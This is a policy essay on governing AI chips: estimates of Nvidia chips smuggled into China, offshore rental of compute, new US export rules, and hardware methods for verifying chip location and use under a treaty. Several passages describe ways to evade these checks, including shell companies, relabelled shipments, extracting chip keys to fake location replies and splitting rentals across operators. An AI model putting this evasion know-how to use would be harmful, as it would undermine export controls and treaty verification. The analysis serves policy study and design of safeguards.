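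South Korea already makes both logic and memory, so the risk there is more that an existing supplier decides to leave than that a new one appears. The European Union has ASML, but no European company makes leading-edge logic. Intel, an American company, makes it in Ireland, while TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is designed for older processes. India's largest chip factory project, by Tata Electronics and the Taiwanese manufacturer Powerchip, is for 28 nm and older processes, which are useful for cars and appliances but far too old for a competitive AI accelerator.

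Saudi Arabia's Humain and the United Arab Emirates' G42 have so far ordered accelerators from American designers, and neither country can make advanced logic chips. Their governments could afford a factory, but it would need experienced engineers and ASML's machines, which supplier states could refuse to sell or sell only on condition of inspection. China is much harder to influence this way because it already has DUV machines, engineers and a memory industry.

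## Smuggling, chip tracking and rented computing

China also obtains advanced AI chips that it can neither make nor lawfully buy. The American export controls of October 2022 and later are the strictest limits any government has tried to put on AI chips, so the number of chips that get past them is the best evidence of how well the parties to an agreement could track the chips it covers. This evidence is imperfect because the United States has enforced its controls without a chip registry or China's help.

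Smugglers need somebody outside China who can order chips lawfully. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two ways to arrange this. A smuggler can set up shell companies that buy small lots from resellers in several countries and ship them on. A smuggler can also run a genuine cloud company as a front, order large numbers of chips directly from a server maker, and send some of them to China. Smugglers often use simple disguises for the shipments. Sellers told reporters they labelled shipments as tea or toys, and The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* describes a ring in Texas that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

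### Estimating a hidden trade

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3% of the world's, roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI modeled both the chips going missing and the chips on sale. The two models should give about the same answer.

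The first model starts from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together they allege that almost 300,000 H100e went missing or went to China. Epoch AI then makes two corrections:

smuggled chips = chips alleged × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The first correction lowers the total, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have arrived. The second raises it and is largely guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities have detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, with 25% as the middle value (a footnote gives 60% as the upper figure). It had no direct evidence for this, so it looked at detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%. The total depends heavily on the rate chosen, since if 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversion were real, the true total would be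 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% but under 190,000 at 80%.

The second model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in mid-2024, and one seller told them that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Following CNAS, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips that year. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, which is near the geometric mean of each range, would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that such sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and the rest go directly to users, which would raise the total to about 146,000.

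Epoch AI widened the ranges for 2025 because fewer reporters counted sellers that year. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier controls. One company reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in those months.

The first model gives a middle value of about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because several cases appear in the evidence for both models and the second model's range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million, is wide enough to overlap with almost any plausible answer. Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their simulated results, which also narrowed the range. The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the lower end of either model's range, so the true total could well be below 290,000.

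Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100e. Part of the gap between that total and Epoch AI's comes from different assumptions about chip types. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its second model, a mistake by CNAS could affect all three.

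CNAS also made a cruder check that doesn't depend on its model. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate, but they suggest that the trade had grown well beyond the fairly low volumes CNAS estimated in late 2023.

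### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If both were much smaller than alleged, the first model's estimate would fall sharply.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the technology included servers full of Nvidia chips. According to the indictment, a front company bought the servers and sent them on through brokers. The prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025, but they allege that most of what the front company ordered ended up there. Epoch AI estimates that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

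Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under criminal investigation in the United States over whether it sent chips to China. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Megaspeed says it obeys export-control laws and will cooperate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

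The Megaspeed gap was found by subtracting the chips on a list of installed equipment from those in import records. A chip registry would use the same calculation, which worked here because both records existed. It revealed a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips but could not show where they had gone, and by then whoever had them might have been using them for months. Under an agreement, inspectors would need to repeat this calculation often for every large owner.

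They would also need to catch much smaller losses. One broker reportedly arranged the sale of servers with 2,400 H100s to a Chinese customer for $120 million. The order was so large that Nvidia staff had to check that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch AI counts the chips among those diverted. Even if an inspection confirmed the buyer, the buyer could still move the chips a week later. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 2,400 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on training runs, in twelve days.

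Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant next to the computing power China already has. This is hard to accept if the allegations are even roughly right, because the alleged diversion equals a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. A loose agreement might still work despite losses of this size, but the draft by Scher and colleagues could not, because it needs a count accurate to well under 0.1%.

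But the United States has hardly tried to track its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, spent about $55 million a year on enforcement when CNAS studied it. CNAS estimates that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million. It proposed fairly basic measures: requiring notice whenever someone exports or resells a controlled chip, rewarding whistleblowers, and giving BIS a larger budget. Export controls without these measures probably leak a good deal more than an agreement with a working registry would.

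### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese developer can use a chip without smuggling it. For example, the developer can send its data over the internet to a Malaysian data centre owned by a Singaporean company and get back a trained model. The chip stays at the location listed in its export papers, so an inspector counting chips there would find none missing.

For several years American rules appeared to let Chinese companies rent computing power from advanced chips. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to receive such chips even at its sites abroad, a requirement that BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. The rule did not expressly cover renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that a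 company selling computing power was not exporting, because it sent its customers no chips, software or technology.

Data centres then grew quickly near China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. That figure does not show how many AI chips they use there, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented computing. Chinese developers can therefore use more computing power, perhaps much more, than a count of the chips in China would show.

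This matters for the problem of many national AI programs because a frontier program can use chips in another country. If an agreement recorded only who owned each chip and where it was, a government could stay within its limits at home while its developers trained larger models abroad. Inspectors would also have to know who was using the chips.

Rented chips are still much easier to govern than smuggled ones. The owner knows where they are, bills a customer for them, and can cut that customer off within minutes. A supplier state that finds smuggled chips in China can do very little about them.

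### The American rule of November 2026

The United States targeted both smuggling and renting with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Department can add countries to the list. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, subject to reporting. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that exports to the United Arab Emirates also require a licence, with an exception for approved companies.

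The part on renting applies in every country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

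With 750 H100s, a developer would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26, so the threshold could well keep a Chinese company from training a frontier model on rented chips. But 750 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, so an agreement that strict would have to cover far smaller rentals.

A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking who a data centre's customers are. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and their indirect owners. If the data centre refuses to give this information, the supplier is treated as knowing about a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train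 models on behalf of a Chinese company, so the company can't avoid it by hiring a foreign go-between.

The rule applies even to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if nothing barred such customers when the chips arrived. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide each application separately, so some of these arrangements may continue.

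The rule has two obvious weak points. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that are linked, so a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. If it trained a single model across all ten, the sites might then count as linked, but no single operator could notice. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of shopping and social media sites. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is computing, which is much harder to establish than the customer's name.

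BIS also tightened the checks at chip factories. Companies that make or package advanced chips need a licence to hand them over if the designer lacks American approval. Holland & Knight expects this to disrupt some Israeli designers immediately. BIS may want the rule because Huawei bought TSMC dies through another Chinese company. The United States is using the chokepoint much as supporters of the supplier argument propose, by asking a handful of factories to check every designer.

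In practice, the rule is close to the strong version of the argument. One supplier state has told data centres everywhere whom they may serve, without negotiating with their host governments. BIS can refuse future chips to data centres that disobey, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. It is too early to know whether the data centres will comply.

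Buyers have some reason to resent how Washington has restricted rented computing. BIS maintains that providing such computing to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although its earlier advice suggested otherwise. WilmerHale adds that BIS had campaigned for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one to regulate renting. Reinterpreting its rules this way will make it harder for Washington to persuade buyers that their supply is secure.

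### Proving where a chip is

Customer records can be false, and an inspector can't be in every data centre. Location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel as evidence of where a chip is. In the usual design, each chip contains a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

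maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. It is usually much closer, because light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre and network equipment adds delays. But inspectors shouldn't count on those delays, since a cheat might find a faster route.

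Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and even at the speed of light a reply from there would take about 13 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out China, and a chip in Johor should easily reply in that time. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within one millisecond to show that the chip was on the Vietnamese side.

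The owner of a chip can delay its reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip's key is nearby. A slow reply could mean that the chip is in China or just that the network is busy. The random number stops anyone from preparing an answer in advance. But someone who extracted the key from the chip could install it in an ordinary computer in Johor, which would answer every request while the chip worked in Shenzhen. A small smuggler probably couldn't extract the key, but a government laboratory might.

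Smugglers can more simply keep the chip off the internet. A missing response will raise suspicion only if someone has a list of the chips that should respond and can demand an explanation for those that don't. CNAS suggests that BIS do this through licensing, by requiring importers to prove periodically that the chips they already own are not in China before they can receive more. A front company could then fool its supplier once, perhaps twice, before its orders stopped. BIS would also learn which exporter had sold the missing chips. Analysts could replace some of the guesswork about detection rates with a count of missing chips, at least for new chips.

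Even a perfect location check would not identify who is using a chip or what the chip is doing, so a rented chip in Malaysia would pass every time. Finding a diverted chip also does not recover it or switch it off.

An agreement would also need more precise location checks than an export control does. The US government mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China. Inspectors enforcing the draft treaty would want to know that it is inside a declared building, and a radius of 1,500 kilometres can't distinguish that building from a secret site across town. To place a chip within one kilometre, the server would have to receive the reply in under seven millionths of a second, which is probably less time than the chip needs to compute its signature. Inspectors would still have to visit and read serial numbers, but location checks could show between visits that chips had not gone far.

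### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced a bill in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory, and in late 2026 Congress was considering attaching it to the annual defence law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. By the same deadline, it would have to issue a rule requiring companies to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, or when there were signs of tampering.

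According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), signal delay, inspections or written assurances from companies could each satisfy the bill. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and its choice could decide whether the law achieves much. A written assurance is close to worthless against a front company, which exists to sign false papers. Infobae reports that signal delay is the hardest method to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in September that it was also the cheapest.

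Rehman, who claims no legal experience, mainly objects to the bill's inspections and deadlines. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, but an owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. The deadline for the first mechanisms has slipped from 180 days in the original version to a year in the later one. Stronger mechanisms would have to wait for a government assessment that could take two years, and the department would then have up to two more years to require them, if it chose to.

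The bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This may be the most useful part of the bill for an international agreement. Rehman wants it to be mandatory because the records could help verify a treaty later. They would make up a large part of the registry that the supplier argument depends on, and they would be much harder to reconstruct once the chips had been through several owners.

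The chip industry opposes the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that complex and costly features could damage trust in American chips abroad. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have technical experts evaluate the methods before requiring any. Senator Cotton's office, which supports the bill, accepts that "no tool is foolproof" but argues that countering the ways smugglers avoid detection requires something more modern than existing enforcement.

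Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with company representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". His account would be weak evidence by itself, because he wants the bill to pass, he has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

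Nvidia's own products make it difficult to argue that chip tracking is infeasible. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip was in. A year later, under pressure from Congress, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. The objection that tracking is untested is stronger. Software that works for cooperative customers may fail when an owner tries to falsify a chip's location, and Congress could reasonably ask independent experts to attack the system before relying on it.

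Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. Operators of advanced chips would need a licence, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. This would address a weakness of location checks, which can find a stolen chip but can't stop it from being used. It would also let the American government decide whether data centres in other countries could keep working. That would confirm the fears of governments that started sovereign AI projects because they worried about being cut off, so the licensing system would be much easier to accept if an international body ran it.

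### When the receiving country helps

Smuggling chips into China is easier because the Chinese government has no duty to stop it. Selling chips that the United States has banned is legal within China, as Epoch AI points out, so sellers can advertise online and talk to reporters. The countries that the chips pass through also have limited duties. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his country does not enforce American export controls, though it does not want companies to use it to get round them. Singapore helped the United States inspect Megaspeed's premises and is investigating whether the company made false declarations. But it is looking for breaches of its own laws, and its authorities did not find enough evidence to charge the Megaspeed executive they questioned.

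A treaty could change this. If China had agreed to register its chips, an unregistered chip would put it in breach, so Beijing would have a reason to outlaw the trade and close down the sellers. Chinese customs officers could open the crates marked as toys, and Chinese police could ask a data centre where it got its servers, which no American investigator can do. Transit countries that joined would be enforcing their own commitments rather than another government's policy. Private smugglers could therefore probably move fewer chips under an agreement that the main countries wanted to keep than they have under American export controls.

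Past chip smuggling may be a poor guide to cheating by a government, which could do more damage with fewer chips. A state that wanted a secret program could tell its customs officers to let the chips through, assign its best engineers to extract keys, and install the chips at a guarded site. It would not need to advertise for buyers, so investigators would lose the evidence from sellers that Epoch AI used for half of its estimate. They could still use the other half, which is the gap between the number of chips that left the factories and the number that inspectors could find.

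## Verifying what chips are used for and enforcing a cap

Accelerators could pass every location check and still be used to train a forbidden model at night after answering customers' questions during the day. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors at a known site have to establish that the declared work happened as the owner says and that the chips did nothing else. The second is usually harder because the owner has to prove that something did not happen, and how much harder depends on where the cap is set.

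### Caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would cap the size of a training run. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest.

| Proposal | Cap (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the cap in 100 days | Share of a year's work at a site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 290 | 0.08% |
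| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | 2,900 | 0.8% |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 290,000 | 79% |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 290,000 | 79% |

The last two columns assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier examples. Exceeding 10^27 FLOP would require an enormous data centre or several large ones working together. One rack of 72 current Nvidia accelerators would be enough for a 10^24 FLOP run, and the owner of a large site could hide such a run because it would take less than a thousandth of the site's yearly computing.

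MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, says it chose such a low cap because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take. It would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that size by mid-2025, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of these models. MIRI accepts that a higher cap would be easier to monitor but gave this little weight.

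Other proposals would let only an international laboratory do the largest permitted training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one by Bilge, which would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would then know where every large lawful run was taking place, though they would still have to rule out unlawful ones elsewhere.

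The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would also limit computing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively. These are the peak 16-bit speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At two-fifths of peak, a cluster at the lower limit would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one at the higher limit would need about 290 days. With a low enough speed limit, inspectors could therefore enforce the cap mainly by counting chips and checking that separate clusters weren't working together, and would have much less need to find out what the chips were doing. But the limit would also restrict large sites that only run existing models.

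### What sixteen H100s can do

The draft by Scher and colleagues applies the same idea to small groups of chips, letting anyone keep up to 16 H100e without monitoring. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100e would take almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about 18 days to pass 10^22.

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. Their figures are safer to plan with because, under the draft, 8-bit operations count in full, so a developer who managed to train this way would reach each limit two and a half times as fast. Two years is still a very long training run, and MIRI thinks somebody might notice it.

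The limit on chip holdings is less effective at enforcing the other two thresholds. Sixteen H100s could exceed the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of older models in six months at the slower rate, or in about ten weeks at the faster one. To make 10^22 FLOP take a year, the draft would have to ban unmonitored ownership of even a single H100.

MIRI accepts this gap because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and it relies on the treaty's research restrictions to keep them harmless. For anything larger, inspectors would have to check what the chips in declared data centres are computing.

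### Methods for checking or limiting use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-related measures for readiness, from already usable to only an idea. The last column of the table below uses these ratings where they apply.

| Method | What it shows or does | What inspectors learn | Chips already sold? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved training records, partly rerun | Whether declared training really happened | Code, data and model, unless a trusted computer keeps them private | Yes, with added equipment | Needs research |
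| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Possibly a great deal, unless the analysis is confidential | Yes, in some versions | Needs research |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Very little | Yes | Usable for rough checks |
| Signed reports from the chip | What software ran, and perhaps how many operations | Only what the report contains | Some recent chips | Commercial versions exist, but not ones secure against states |
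| Renewable licences | Stop a chip that lacks permission | Very little | Perhaps, if in firmware | Needs research |
| Limits on links between chips | Make large training runs slow | Almost nothing | Yes, by changing the network | Fairly near if outside the chip, speculative if inside |

### Saved records and reruns

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. A developer who periodically saves the weights, and records which data was used between saves, gives others a record they can use to repeat the steps. Jia and colleagues proposed this as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* adapted the method to check compliance with treaties.

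In Shavit's scheme, as Ansari describes it, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. The fingerprints can go to a server that inspectors trust, so the developer can't rewrite them later. Inspectors pick some chips at random and ask the developer to explain the fingerprints from those chips. The developer provides the training records, and a computer that both sides trust repeats part of the training run from one snapshot to check whether the result matches the next. If it doesn't, or if a fingerprint doesn't belong to any declared run, the developer has to explain the discrepancy.

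Inspectors don't have to rerun everything. Suppose undeclared training took up a share f of a site's chip time, and inspectors checked n moments of chip activity at random:

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)^n

At a site with 100,000 H100s, two checks would give a 95% chance of catching a run of 10^27 FLOP that used 79% of the year's computing. For the same chance of catching a smaller run, inspectors would need about 380 checks at 10^25 FLOP and about 3,800 at 10^24. Real inspections would need more, because these figures assume that every check gives the right answer and that the owner can't predict which moments inspectors will choose.

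Nobody has yet shown that such checks are secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun as an unsolved problem. Another difficulty is that the trusted computer has to hold a developer's code, data and model, which may be worth billions, and neither side will use it if the other could secretly copy them. Shavit considered mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the model, which would remove the need for a trusted computer, but found them too inefficient for large training runs.

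### Measuring from outside the chip

Reruns can confirm the work an owner declares, but inspectors also need to know how much work the chips did in total. They could estimate this with power meters and other sensors, then subtract the work that they have verified:

unexplained computing = estimated total − verified work

If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the site passes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. Its success depends on accuracy. A 1% error at a site with 100,000 H100s could hide 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough for a dozen runs at the draft treaty's cap but only about a hundredth of a 10^27 FLOP run. Electricity use is also an imperfect guide to the number of operations, because some programs use chips much more efficiently than others. An owner could declare a wasteful program, run an efficient one,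 and use the spare capacity for something else.

Sensors can also help identify the type of work chips are doing. Ansari reports that software has recognized AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model. But nobody tried to fool the software in those tests, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power readings alone raise a false alarm. A cloud company runs so many jobs that even a low rate of false alarms would produce more than inspectors could check.

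Network taps would provide much better evidence. A tap copies the data that passes between chips, and a secure computer checks whether the declared program would have produced it. Because this data includes pieces of the model, both sides would have to examine the taps and agree on what leaves the building.

The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). Its designers, Petrie and colleagues, propose putting an extra processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it could monitor everything that goes in and out, count operations and enforce agreed rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie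 and colleagues think strong physical security could take several years, so the first versions might be secure enough to catch a company breaking the rules, but not a government.

### Signed reports from the chip

A chip can also produce a record of what it runs, using the same kind of secret key as in location checks. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature, then records which software it loads. It signs this record with its key, and anyone who trusts the maker can check the signature. Such a record could confirm that a chip ran an approved program, or that a run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the model or the data.

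Nvidia's H100 already has much of what verification needs, because cloud customers want proof that nobody has interfered with their work. It also has counters that record how many operations it performs, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest choice against an owner who wants to cheat. Frontier training runs use thousands of accelerators. According to Ansari, the secure mode on Nvidia's chips could not yet cover work spread over several accelerators, though the company had said it would add this.

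*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that features inside the chip could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. They are also the hardest to trust, because the owner can take the chip apart and a foreign buyer may suspect the maker of hiding something in it. Ansari thinks attacks on individual chips matter less than people fear, because even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. He would settle for chips that show signs of tampering when inspectors examine them, much as nuclear inspectors use seals that are easy to break but hard to restore.

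### Licences that expire

The other methods are meant to detect violations while or after they happen, but licensing could stop a chip from running without a permit. The chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, which signs a permit containing that number and a computing allowance. The chip checks the signature, runs until it has used up the allowance, and then must request a new permit. Because each permit is valid for only one random number, the owner can't reuse an old one.

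Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 design by James Petrie that would put the check in a chip's firmware. Owners of some existing chips could in principle install it as an update, but Scher and colleagues point out that they could also decline to. In a later design, Petrie would spread up to 10,000 tiny locks across the chip itself, each controlling something the chip needs to work. Together the locks would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors, but this design would only work on new chips. Ansari describes a milder scheme that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed.

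A licence limits how much a chip computes but doesn't show what the chip is computing. If an authority divided 10^24 operations equally among 10,000 H100s, each chip would use up its share in less than three days of training. Chips that only ran existing models for customers would use up their shares too. The authority would have to renew their licences repeatedly, and couldn't safely do so without other evidence that the chips weren't training a model. Licences are therefore better for punishing violations or disabling stolen chips than for detecting violations.

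Whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's AI. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments, or from all of them. A majority rule would protect a country from any single rival, but not from a coalition. If approval had to be unanimous, one hostile government could stop everyone else's chips by withholding its approval.

### Limits on links between chips

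Chips that train a model together must exchange results repeatedly. For a model with 100 billion weights, one exchange at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes, and ordinary training repeats this every few seconds. An answer to a customer's question is only a few kilobytes, so a slow link can carry millions of answers but would slow training severely. The US government has considered limiting links to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group of chips. At that speed, each 200-gigabyte exchange would take over three minutes.

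*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and owners could probably adapt existing data centres with small changes. Of all the methods, this one is the least intrusive and could be ready soonest.

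But chips in one group could still train together. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, though it would need six years to reach 10^25 and over 600 years to reach 10^27. The draft treaty would therefore need smaller groups or another check. A looser agreement could rely on slow links for a long time.

How long slow links between chips can limit training depends on how training methods change. Developers have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. The chips that trained one of them, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only every 38 minutes, so slow links do little to hinder this kind of training. It remains unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training.

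### When the methods could be ready

None of the three main reviews concludes that inspectors could reliably check what chips are used for with today's technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which drew on 18 expert interviews, found a plausible answer to every technical problem it identified but gave no overall timeline. It predicts that owners will be able to evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that they expect to work after five years of serious effort. It requires purpose-built devices in the data centres and one shared data centre that all sides have inspected and trust.

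Ansari is more pessimistic. He expects built-in methods to need between 18 months and four years of development, then another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Counting from his April 2026 paper, that would take until between late 2031 and 2034. He also estimates that by 2032 to 2036, chipmaking may have spread to enough countries that nobody could impose such features. These dates leave very little time to spare, and he found that the methods best suited to a treaty are mostly the least developed.

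The difference between five years and eight comes largely from how each plan handles chips already in use. Ansari would wait for new chips to replace them, while Harack and colleagues would put much of the checking equipment around them. Scher and colleagues think fitting devices to existing chips might take one or two years if inspectors already know where the chips are. Working with existing chips seems more sensible for an agreement that governments want soon, even if the added equipment is less exact than a purpose-built chip.

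All of these dates are rough. Ansari's figures come from a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues also use. Aarne and Scher both co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, so the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates also count from the start of serious work, which may not have begun. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the year after Aarne's study, and in April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had built the FlexHEG or Petrie's locks, or tested them against physical attack. He relied on published work, so chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

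The reviews also focus on training runs above the draft treaty's cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the cap. Even if the paper's methods worked as planned, they might miss the smallest runs that the draft forbids.

Until the technology is ready, inspectors would have to do more of the verification in person. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Inspectors living near a data centre could check the cables, watch who comes and goes, and interview staff. Whistleblowers could also help, though this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

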